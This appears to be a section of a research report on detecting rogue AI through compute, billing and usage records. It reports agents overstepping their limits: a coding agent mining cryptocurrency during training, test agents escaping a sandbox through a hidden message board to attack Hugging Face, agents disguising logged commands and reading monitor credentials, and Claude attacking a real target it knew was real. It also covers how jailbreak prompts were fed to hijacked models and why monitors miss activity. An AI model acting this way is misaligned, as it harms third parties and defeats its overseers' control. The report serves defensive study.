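The recorded attacks were large enough to be expensive. Sysdig saw 61,000 requests within three hours on one day in July 2024. *Attackers are hijacking company AI* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes in May 2026, before the service slowed the traffic. Many of the requests appeared to come from the attacker's own customers. CrowdStrike gave no final bill for that case.

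A single request looks legitimate because it comes with a valid key and asks for something models normally do. Shivam lists signs that appear only in the pattern of requests: a sudden increase in volume, models or regions the company does not usually use, and activity outside business hours. The company can miss all of these if it treats AI use as a finance matter and waits for the monthly bill.

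The text of the requests would be more informative, but the victim may not have it. In the Amazon service that Sysdig studied, the standard log recorded which account had called which model, but the customer had to turn on a separate log to keep the text. Where Sysdig had the text, about 95% of it was role-play, much of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university working on a project about chatbots. Some attackers avoided accounts that kept the text, so this sample probably comes from the less careful ones. Still, it suggests that an owner who finds unexplained use of a model should first suspect people who want free access.

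### The agent that Symantec caught

In October 2026, Symantec, another security company, described an attack in which the stolen model was supposed to do the hacking. Its researchers had set up a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* that the attackers mistook it for a working model and sent it their full instructions.

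The attackers instructed the model to scan the internet for targets, break into them, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The attackers also supplied about 74 tools and text meant to stop a commercial model from refusing. A day later, a second request arrived from a different address with a script, apparently written for camera servers, for installing mining software.

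The human operators chose the goal, the methods and the tools, and decided that nobody would supervise the work. They left the model to pick the targets and plan each attack. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, notes that the decoy ran none of the tools. The capture is therefore good evidence of what the operators wanted, but it contains no decisions by the agent.

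The headline *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) implies that the AI acted on its own, although its operators had written the "Skynet" instruction. The agent fits the broad definition of a rogue AI because it used hijacked models without their owners' consent. But it was designed to obey criminals, and the capture contains no evidence that it had any aim of its own.

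### A criminal, a criminal's agent or a rogue AI?

If a company finds a cryptocurrency miner on one of its servers and a large bill for model access, both could be the work of a criminal acting by hand, an agent like the one Symantec described, or an AI that no human was directing. The bill, the chip load and the mining-pool traffic could be identical in all three cases.

Some evidence can show that software, rather than a person, carried out an attack. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) uses the timing of an attacker's responses to help separate people, simple programs and agents built on language models. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a hacking tool that put special markers around the output of its commands so that other software could find the output. A person reading a screen would not need these markers. But both kinds of evidence are as consistent with a criminal's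 agent as with a rogue AI.

The instructions are more useful. In the Symantec case, they gave the model the role of a fictional companion devoted to the operator, which suggests a human author. But a rogue AI that hijacked another model would also have to send it instructions, and could write them in a similar style. Investigators would then need to find out where the instructions came from.

Investigators usually identify human thieves through evidence other than usage records. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that researchers traced one operation to somebody who used the name "Hecker". The name appeared on the operation's control panel, and the operation's websites shared technical records with a business that others had already accused of attacking competitors. Failing to find a person would do little to show that an AI was responsible,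 since competent criminals also try to avoid leaving such links.

The evidence may also be split between victims. The owner of the hijacked model could have a record of the instructions, while the company the agent broke into can see only the effects. In May 2026, Sysdig saw an agent reach a victim's internal database but could not see the model directing it. Investigators would have a better chance of reconstructing the attack if the two victims compared records.

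An owner can stop the loss by cancelling the stolen key and shutting down the miner, without knowing who is responsible. But if nobody investigates further, a rogue AI's activity could be recorded as ordinary theft while the AI keeps running somewhere else.

### Where the comparison with miners breaks down

A miner earns money only while it runs, and at a tenth of the speed it earns roughly a tenth as much. A rogue AI could achieve its goal with much less compute. By the earlier estimate, it might break into a company in two hours using one server, and it could then leave the server idle. The commercial systems on the campus network detected even the easier miners an average of five days later than MineShark did.

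The same is true of LLMjacking. Criminals who resell access want as many customers as possible, which produces large bursts of requests. An AI that used the access only for itself could be much less conspicuous. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a highly active agent would cost $75 a day, about a six-hundredth of the victim's daily cost in Sysdig's first worst case. If each of the 100,000 steps in the Symantec instructions took one request, the whole attack would need half as many requests as CrowdStrike's attacker sent in two minutes. Spread over a month, those requests would average just over two a minute.

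Miners also depend on pools, so defenders can stop them there. Harme describes how Akamai got pools to ban the servers through which hijacked machines did their mining. A model provider can similarly close an account that an AI is using. But an AI that runs its own weights needs neither a pool nor a provider, and its network traffic need not follow a fixed pattern.

Thieves mine coins to sell them, so they need an address to receive the coins, and investigators can sometimes trace that address. A rogue AI might not need income. If it did mine to raise money, as an agent called ROME did in a case described in the next section, it would leave the same traces as any other miner. If it paid for its compute honestly, no chips or money would be missing, and the best evidence would be the customer record discussed above.

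A rogue AI would have fewer suitable machines to exploit than a miner would. Mining software can run on ordinary processors, including those in camera servers, but a leading model needs AI chips that few organisations own.

### Machines that nobody meters

A cloud customer at least gets a bill. A company that runs an open model on its own server pays for the hardware and electricity, but nobody counts the tokens or charges for each request. Clark calls such capacity "unmetered and unattributed". Independent researchers have found about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet in more than 130 countries. Ollama is a popular program for hosting models, and by default it does not ask for a password.

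In June 2026, somebody used one of these servers for eight and a half hours to run an automated hacking tool, and came back two days later. Sysdig happened to be watching the server and recorded the instructions. An ordinary owner would have seen only a higher load and an open connection. Clark points out that an owner who has left a server exposed is probably not checking its logs either. The tool attacked only private practice networks, and Clark says its developer's intention is still unclear, although using the server without permission was illegal in any case.

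That tool asked for several openly released models, three of them with only four to eight billion weights. Compressed to half a byte per weight, a model with eight billion weights takes up about 4 GB, which fits on many home computers. A model with 70 billion weights, which the tool also requested, would need about 35 GB. An AI that needed only the smaller models could choose from a very large number of machines.

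On a home computer, the remaining evidence is mostly physical. A desktop with a graphics card that draws 400 watts around the clock uses 9.6 kWh a day, about a third as much as an average American household. The owner might hear the fan before seeing the electricity bill, and would probably blame a faulty program. If the machine worked for only an hour or two a day, the extra use could easily pass for gaming.

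Running a leading model across many home computers would be much slower. If the model were split across 20 machines and each handover took 50 milliseconds, every token would take at least a second. A single agent could then write at most 86,400 tokens a day, compared with 5 million for Bollinger and colleagues' highly active agent. The network could serve many agents at once, but each would still be slow. The machines would also have to exchange data constantly, which an internet provider might notice if it looked for such traffic.

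Researchers found the 175,000 exposed servers by scanning from outside, without waiting for the owners to check them, and a company can scan its own addresses in the same way. Decoys can also help, because a decoy has no authorised users and any attempt to use it deserves some attention. Symantec recorded more than 127,000 requests this way, from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people or programs searching for exposed models and trying stolen keys, so the researchers still had to pick out the agent's instructions from many ordinary criminal requests. Decoys also catch only thieves who look for other people's machines, and an AI running on a computer its owner had willingly lent it would have no reason to do that.

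## What raised the alarm when AI agents took resources?

Security software, victims and reviews of agents' transcripts exposed most of the known cases. One agent used its owner's chips to mine cryptocurrency, but the first warning came from a firewall. In the largest case, hundreds of agents attacked another company while running on compute their developer had given them, so the attack itself left little or no unexplained compute use to find.

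These agents were rogue in the broad sense of acting without permission. Unlike the agent whose instructions Symantec captured, they attacked organisations that no human had told them to attack. But nothing published about them shows an AI trying to seize power, and most were trying to complete a test or a training task.

### ROME

ROME is a coding agent built by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. The team described the mining in its paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), and news outlets reported it in March 2026.

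During training, ROME practised tasks by running code in sandboxes, which are meant to isolate a program from other systems. Alibaba Cloud's firewall then raised a burst of severe alerts about the training servers. Something on them was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected an ordinary problem, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside intruder, which was reasonable given how common criminal mining is. But the alerts kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred when the agent was running code. The agent had caused the traffic by using some of the team's GPUs for mining and opening a remote-access connection to an outside address, and its logs recorded both actions.

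*Let It Flow* reports that the mining took compute from training and raised costs, but it gives no figures in chips, hours or dollars. It also doesn't mention anyone noticing the cost before the firewall alerts.

Chip load may have been a poor guide to mining in any case. In this kind of training, the agent attempts many tasks at once, and a few attempts take much longer than the rest, leaving many chips underused until they finish. The team's software can also move chips between running the agent and updating its weights. In a daily average, mining during idle periods might therefore have looked like useful work, though a chip-by-chip check could have caught it.

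There is good evidence that ROME mined cryptocurrency, but not that it wanted money. The paper does not establish a motive, though some news accounts gave one. It reports that no prompt asked for mining or an outside connection, and that the assigned tasks required neither. It calls both "instrumental side effects" of training. The phrase could suggest a plan, since "instrumental" in AI safety often means useful for some further goal, but the paper identifies no such goal, quotes none of the agent's reasoning and does not say who would have received the coins.

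### Five warnings at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package server. They found ways to leave each other messages on that server and eventually to reach the internet through it.

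OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes several occasions when somebody could have recognised the problem:

| Date | What people or systems noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a scan of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
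| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the package server unavailable | Responders found a break-in and rebuilt the server, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests involving identities and permissions | Responders began stopping the tests within six hours |

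The June alert gave OpenAI a good chance to prevent the attack. Two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. OpenAI does not explain why the staff on call let the test continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a network scan may have looked like part of the test.

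The July outage was the closest thing to a resource signal. Agents used the server so heavily that it stopped working, and investigators then found that the agents had gained administrator access. Responders removed that access and fixed the weakness that had allowed it. But the agents exploited the same server in a different way and reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after testing resumed.

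Fortune (2026) reported in early August that the agents had used the message board without OpenAI's knowledge. According to OpenAI's later report, some staff had seen the board in May and June, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert on 19 July.

OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI reads agents' reasoning and actions and alerts staff to dangerous behaviour. It says this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after learning what the agents had done and gives no false-alarm rate.

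### What the victim saw

Hugging Face detected the intrusion by combining several weak signals, none of which revealed the attack on its own. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in security telemetry.

The agents moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been slower. It used AI again to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days.

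The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but when it made the attack public on 16 July, it did not know which model was involved or who was running it.

The two companies made the connection four days later. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a conference talk by OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them. OpenAI's report adds that Hugging Face's evidence also included the address of OpenAI's package server and an outside account where the agents had stored files.

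The discovery was partly luck. The alert on 19 July came from a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, partly by agents running a different model. If the agents had not attacked those systems, the discovery might have depended on Hugging Face recognising the server's address.

### Hundreds of attackers on approved compute

The best independent evidence on the size of the attack comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for the test; if that means at least 20,000, at most about 3.5% of them joined the attack.

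In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said the models had used "a substantial amount of inference compute" looking for a way onto the internet, but it gave no figure. That compute was part of an approved test. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it let some of them reason for much longer than it allows for customers. In a ledger of approved jobs, all the chip-hours would have appeared under ExploitGym, so none would have been unexplained.

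Limits on individual agents did not cap what they could do together. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that when the agent that founded the message board ran low on its computing budget, it passed its work to a successor with more resources. The project could therefore have continued without either agent exceeding its budget.

The attack may also have needed few chips. OpenAI has not published how many tokens the agents used, but at the earlier figures of 5 million tokens a day per agent and 5,000 a second per server, 700 agents would need about eight servers, or 65 chips. These agents reasoned at great length, so the true figure could be much higher. If nobody had approved the compute, even ten times the estimate, or 650 chips, would fit within the 1% of unexplained use in the earlier 100,000-chip ledger.

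OpenAI's account of its initial response does not mention compute or cost records. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so this part relies on OpenAI's own account. The company's plans for better monitoring cover identities, network traffic, unusual workloads and agents' reasoning, but not a routine comparison of chip-hours with approved jobs.

Token records might have been more useful if someone had compared the effort spent on each task with the results. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and at least some of those 198 were probably impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with larger reasoning allowances were also more likely to use the board. A search for long runs without progress would therefore have pointed to the right part of the test, but long failures are normal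 in a test this hard, so someone would still have had to read the transcripts.

For its investigation, METR had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. It estimates that the investigation, including its own experiments, used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models.

The transcripts were not entirely reliable either. In about 7% of those METR evaluated, an agent had disguised at least one of its commands as a different one. All the changes METR saw were small. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors rely on.

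The agents eventually created some resources that nobody had requested. On 19 July, they started their own workloads in OpenAI's cloud environment and set up load balancers, which direct incoming traffic to servers. Responders later shut down six workloads that agents had created. Comparing everything that was running with everything staff had requested could have exposed these. A daily bill would probably have come too late, since OpenAI's timeline shows that agents created some workloads at 16:35 and that these were deleted at 17:11.

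Agents also read the login details for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these details, but such access might let an agent interfere with the evidence against it.

### The Modal customer

The attack also passed through Modal Labs, a company that rents out compute. A Modal customer had put an application online that let anyone run code without a password. From 9 July, agents used it as a base for the attack on Hugging Face. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed this to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

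Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident* states that its platform was not compromised and that no other customer's workloads were affected. Neither this note nor OpenAI's report mentions an unusual bill or a jump in usage, and neither company says how much compute was involved.

There may have been little to notice. The application existed to run strangers' code, so a record of it doing so would have looked normal. The agents' models were running on OpenAI's chips, and most of the uses that OpenAI lists for the customer's machine involved forwarding requests and files, which takes little processing. The machine was probably valuable mainly because its internet connection was outside OpenAI's control.

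The customer was real, so an identity check would not have led Modal to investigate. The customer's network logs might have, because they could have shown connections to Hugging Face that the application had no obvious need for.

### What other companies found when they looked

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incident was in April.

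A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the models connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access. The models at first assumed the real systems were part of the exercise, but one carried on after recognising that its target was real.

Compute totals would have been almost useless here because the six runs were only about one in every 23,500 runs, and Anthropic had approved all of them. Anthropic started reading transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It says that watching the logs as the tests ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

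The agents had left plenty of other evidence. One scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a company's application. Another published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. PyPI's security system removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

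The agent that published the package had needed an email account, and some providers required a phone number. It tried to get money to pay for a number and failed. The requirement delayed the agent, but it found another provider that did not ask for one.

Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Its model exploited a weakness in another company's system after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. It was less clear how Meta found out. That month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter requesting a timeline from Meta, including exactly when and how it first detected the activity.

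The software developer Simon Willison has collected many of the later disclosures. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, describes several that outsiders brought to light:

- Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May during tests run by Irregular. Google knew by July but confirmed it only in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked.
- Also in September, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis.
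- Most of the same researchers then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, in May.
- The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own records and found OpenAI agents there too. They had edited pages, generated heavy traffic and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases.

The agents' traffic to Wikimedia was a resource signal because it used the foundation's servers. But Wikimedia didn't announce its findings until October, nearly five months after the edits began. A popular public website gets a lot of automated traffic, so heavy use alone gives it little reason to suspect a rogue AI.

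In May, RubyGems stopped accepting new users after somebody published hundreds of malicious packages over two days, according to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*. At the time, this looked like a deliberate attack on RubyGems staff. It may have been the attack that researchers later attributed to OpenAI's agents, but the similar timing does not prove it.

People outside the tests sometimes spotted the problem. Willison describes a July test by the UK AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented a second reviewer to support its proposal. A human reader warned publicly that the code contained malware.

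### Which signals worked?

The table lists only the cases where it is reasonably clear what first raised the alarm, so it leaves out Meta and Google.

| Case | What exposed the agents | Whose compute ran the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | Firewall alerts about network traffic | The developer's, approved for training but partly diverted to mining |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The victim's security telemetry, then stolen credentials that linked it to OpenAI | OpenAI's, approved for testing |
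| Claude's three break-ins | A review of old transcripts | Anthropic's or its partner's, approved for testing |
| Messages on public wikis | Outside researchers who found the messages | OpenAI's, approved for training |
| RubyGems | An investigation by outside researchers | OpenAI's, purpose unclear |
| Wikimedia | A search of its own records after other cases became public | OpenAI's, probably approved for training |

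The ROME case is the only one of these in which agents are known to have diverted AI chips to a different kind of work, and even there the alarm came from network traffic. If ROME had used the same chips for something that needed no outside connection, the firewall might not have flagged anything.

In the other cases, the agents mainly took access, data or the use of somebody else's server. The victims could see some of the effects but not the chips the agents ran on. The developers owned or rented those chips, or had paid for the tests, but they had no reason to question the chip-hours. Comparing the victims' records with the developers' would have helped, as it did when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials.

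Warning signs were often available well before anyone understood them, but people attributed them to an outside intruder, a hacking test working as intended, a broken server or ordinary malware. More sensors might not have corrected those mistakes. In OpenAI's case, staff already had the evidence, and a rule to stop a test after any unapproved internet access could have prevented the attack.

### What about the cases nobody found?

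We can't tell from these cases how often rogue agents escape notice, because a case becomes public only if someone detects and discloses it. Disclosure can also take months, as with Google's incident, which became public four months after it happened.

Detected cases are also likely to be the more conspicuous ones. An agent that scans 9,000 targets or joins 700 others in an attack leaves far more evidence than one that copies a single file and stops. Most of the known agents were working inside a developer's own tests or training runs, where the developer could later read the transcripts. A developer would not have transcripts from an AI running on stolen chips.

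Anthropic's review illustrates the problem with estimating a total. The number of real cases is roughly:

real cases = cases found ÷ detection rate

The review found six affected runs. The true total would be 12 if it caught half of them, and 60 if it caught a tenth. Anthropic has not published a detection rate, but it could estimate one by planting known examples among the transcripts and counting how many its reviewers found.

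These cases also don't prove that compute records are useless. If the six cases in the table were a random sample, and billing or chip records exposed none of them, such records could still expose up to about 39% of cases in general, because at that rate six misses in a row would happen about one time in 20. The sample is also far from random, since several of the cases involve the same company and perhaps the same group of agents.

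None of the published accounts describes anyone routinely comparing measured compute with approved work and finding nothing wrong. Compute records may therefore have raised no alarms only because nobody was checking them. A developer could test this by starting a small unapproved job on its own cluster, without telling the staff who monitor it, and recording how long they take to notice.

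## How often would an alarm be false?

If a provider used a single test to search all its accounts for rogue AIs, nearly every alarm would be false, even if the test was very accurate. Rogue AIs are presumably rare, so the small share of innocent customers who set off the test would far outnumber them. A second test can help a lot, but only if innocent customers don't tend to set off both tests for the same reason.

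### One rogue account in a million

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and a rogue AI is using one of them. The provider runs a "jump test", which looks for sudden increases in use. It has a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The test will probably catch the rogue account, but it will also flag about 1,000 of the 999,999 innocent ones, so a flagged account has only about a 0.1% chance of being rogue.

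*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the general formula, which in this case is:

share of alarms that are real = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

Here r is the share of accounts that are rogue, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the chance that an alarm is real, while cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would make that chance almost ten times as high. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same point about detecting hackers. It argues that the false-alarm rate limits how well a detector performs, and that the rate needed may sometimes be too low to achieve.

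The provider could add a "night test", which flags accounts that are busy all night and has a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the tests are independent and the provider investigates only accounts that both tests flag, about ten false alarms remain. Each account investigated then has about an 8% chance of being rogue. That is quite useful, because the provider could contact all 11 or so customers in a day.

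However, a single cause may set off both tests. An agent stuck in a loop, for example, can raise the bill and also run all night. Suppose such agents cause 300 of the jump test's 1,000 false alarms, and all 300 also set off the night test. The night test then removes 99% of the other 700 but none of the 300, which leaves 307 false alarms.

| Tests an account must fail | Chance of catching the rogue account | False alarms | Flagged accounts that are rogue |
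|---|---|---|---|
| Jump test only | 95% | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Jump and night tests, independent | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Jump and night tests, with a shared cause | 90% | 307 | 0.3% |
| Jump test and two independent tests as good as the night test | 86% | 0.1 | 90% |

The excellent result in the last row depends on three independent tests, which would be hard to find. Each extra requirement also gives the rogue account another chance to escape detection. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses this trade-off for systems that count how many suspicious attributes a person matches. As the required number rises, false alarms fall very quickly, but beyond a certain point the system starts to miss many of its targets.

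The best second test would probably use a different kind of evidence from the first. If the first test detects a jump in tokens, a customer saying they have never heard of the work is much closer to independent evidence than a jump in the bill, which is almost the same measurement.

A larger share of a single test's alarms are real where rogue behaviour is more common. In Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests, six of 141,006 runs involved break-ins. A test as accurate as the jump test would have raised about 141 false alarms and caught five or six of the runs with break-ins, so about 4% of its alarms would have been real.

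### How detectors perform in practice

Security teams already deal with very low base rates. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Another 27% were attempts that failed. In 49% of cases, the rule had correctly matched the activity it was written for, but the activity had a legitimate business explanation. More accurate sensors would not have removed those alerts, because ruling them out required knowing whether somebody had approved the activity.

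*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests a closer case, in which attackers take over AI agents. One detector scored a hijacked agent above a normal one about 88% of the time. But at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of cases, and an estimated 250 or so when they made up 0.1%.

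The result also depended on which harmless cases the researchers included. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of alerts were real when all the harmless cases were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real when all of them were hard to tell from attacks. A provider that measured its false-alarm rate on typical customers could therefore get many more false alarms than it expected from customers who run many agents.

Microsoft's results are much better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts to be correct. Most of the errors came from ambiguous evidence or feedback, or from harmless administrative work that resembled an attack. But this system looks for missed activity within security incidents, where real attacks are presumably far more common than among all accounts. It also combines several kinds of evidence. Compute records may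 therefore be useful for checking an existing suspicion, as well as for finding new ones.

### Innocent causes of unexplained use

Hale (2026) reports in *Most businesses say they've been caught out by unexpected high AI bills* that 82% of businesses have had unexpected or unplanned bills. If even 1% of a provider's million accounts had such a bill in a given month, the provider would have 10,000 bills to explain, of which perhaps one would be caused by a rogue AI.

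| Cause | What the records might show | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Jobs that repeatedly fail and restart | Error logs |
| Agent stuck in a loop | Many requests but no finished work | The agent's transcript |
| Forgotten machine | A steady charge and almost no load | Who created it, and when |
| Staff experiment | Busy chips, a familiar login and no job record | Asking the person |
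| Ordinary theft | An unfamiliar address or region | Cancelling the key, though this does not identify the thief |

An agent can get stuck for a trivial reason. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) describes an agent that a financial company used to correct its accounts. A corrupted entry made one of the agent's tools fail, and the agent kept trying to fix the entry. It made more than 15,000 calls in under an hour and spent about $50,000.

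*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes another agent, whose operator had asked it to scan a hobbyists' computer network. A server costing $5–10 a month could have done the job, but the agent rented five large machines and ran up a bill of $6,531 in 24 hours. A search for rogue AI would look for something close to this, an agent acquiring computing that nobody expected, but this agent was doing its assigned job wastefully.

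Forgotten and oversized machines are probably common too. *Why cloud bills can grow faster than companies expect* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a survey in which 753 technical staff and executives estimated that 29% of their cloud spending was wasted. The figure is their own guess, and the survey came from Flexera, which sells tools for managing such spending. Much of this waste would not look like a rogue AI, because forgotten machines are often idle, and chip load would distinguish an idle machine from one doing unexplained work.

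These surveys do not break down unexplained use by cause, so an owner cannot use them to estimate how likely each explanation is. An owner could find out by recording the cause of every odd bill for a few months. Those records would also show which innocent causes trigger several tests at once.

The size of a bill is a poor indicator of its cause. In Sysdig's first worst case, stolen model access would cost the victim $46,080 a day. The looping agent spent slightly more than that in under an hour. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a developer who had 100 agents working for him at a cost of about $43,000 a day.

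### Why normal use keeps changing

A test has to compare compute use with a normal level, and that level is changing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November that capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that the number of people using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Use also grew among non-programmers. In June, the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output as in November 2025.

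OpenAI's researchers changed their habits even faster. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and one in ten was using more than $7,000. By November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. An alarm set at $1,000 a day would have flagged fewer than half of the researchers in August but most of them by November.

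Raising the threshold to $20,000 would make the alarm go off much less often, but would also make it almost useless against a small rogue AI. The median researcher's compute use costs about thirty times as much as the highly active agent that Bollinger and colleagues priced at $75 a day, and more than three times as much as an eight-chip server. A fixed limit therefore tends either to flag nearly everybody or to miss nearly all the activity that matters.

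Agents have also made activity outside working hours a weaker sign of rogue AI. By mid-August, OpenAI's research agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. A test for night-time activity that worked well in 2025 might now flag much of the research staff. Bollinger and colleagues already gave non-stop activity the lowest detection value of their 12 traces, because it is easy to mimic.

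Approved work can also move suddenly between projects. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted experiments on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The total hardly changed, since the increase offset about 85% of the fall. Alarms on each project might have produced several false alarms that week, but an alarm on the total probably would not have gone off.

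### Sudden jumps and slow growth

One response is to compare each account with its own past. *Catching rogue AI behavior with identity-aware analytics*, by Lu, Johnson and Kumar, describes such a system at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. It compares the cost of each AI session with the account's 95th percentile over the previous 30 days, the level that 95% of its sessions stay below. The system raises an alert only if a session costs more than twice that level and is also among the most expensive 1% in the whole organisation, which at Cloudflare meant at least $200.

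The two conditions should greatly reduce trivial alerts, though Lu and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate. They describe an agent that always spends $5 a session and suddenly spends $50, which a fixed limit could miss. Their own system would also miss this jump because of its $200 minimum.

A different kind of test adds up small increases over time:

running total = yesterday's total + today's use − usual use − allowance

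The total never goes below zero, and the alarm goes off when it passes a set limit. The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. If an account's daily use varies randomly around 100 chip-hours with a standard deviation of 10, a jump alarm at 131 chip-hours would give a false alarm about once in 1,000 days. A cumulative test with an allowance of 5 and a limit of 50 would give false alarms about as often. Across a million such accounts, either method would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms a day.

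| Change in daily use | Average delay with the jump alarm | Average delay with the cumulative test |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 50 chip-hours and stays there | 1 day | 2 days |
| Rises by 10 chip-hours and stays there | About 55 days | About 10 days |
| Grows by 1 chip-hour every day | Just under 3 weeks | About 2 weeks |

The cumulative test is much better at finding a small, lasting increase because it combines many measurements, as the power tracker did with its five-minute windows. The jump alarm is slightly faster when the change is large. An owner could use both, but each would add false alarms.

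These delays assume that the figure for usual use stays fixed at 100. If the owner keeps updating that figure, slow growth becomes normal. In a system like Cloudflare's, an account whose sessions cost 1% more each day would never reach twice its recent 95th percentile, even though their cost would rise nearly 38-fold in a year. A cumulative test against a recent average would do better, because a growing account always stays above its recent average.

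But many innocent accounts are growing too. Epoch AI estimates that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently doubled about every month, which is growth of roughly 2.3% a day. A sensitive cumulative test would flag almost all of these accounts. The owner could subtract the growth of similar accounts, but a rogue AI whose use grew no faster than theirs would then go undetected. Comparing use with a list of approved jobs avoids this problem, provided somebody keeps the list up to date and knows roughly how much compute each job needs.

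Treating rare events as suspicious can also fail when an attack produces many alerts at once. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) describes a dataset in which 62% of alerts were harmless successful logins spread through the day and 31% came from an attack that lasted only two minutes. Within a short window, the attack produced so many alerts that the scoring method rated them as more normal than the logins. A longer window would help, and so would counting affected accounts instead of alerts.

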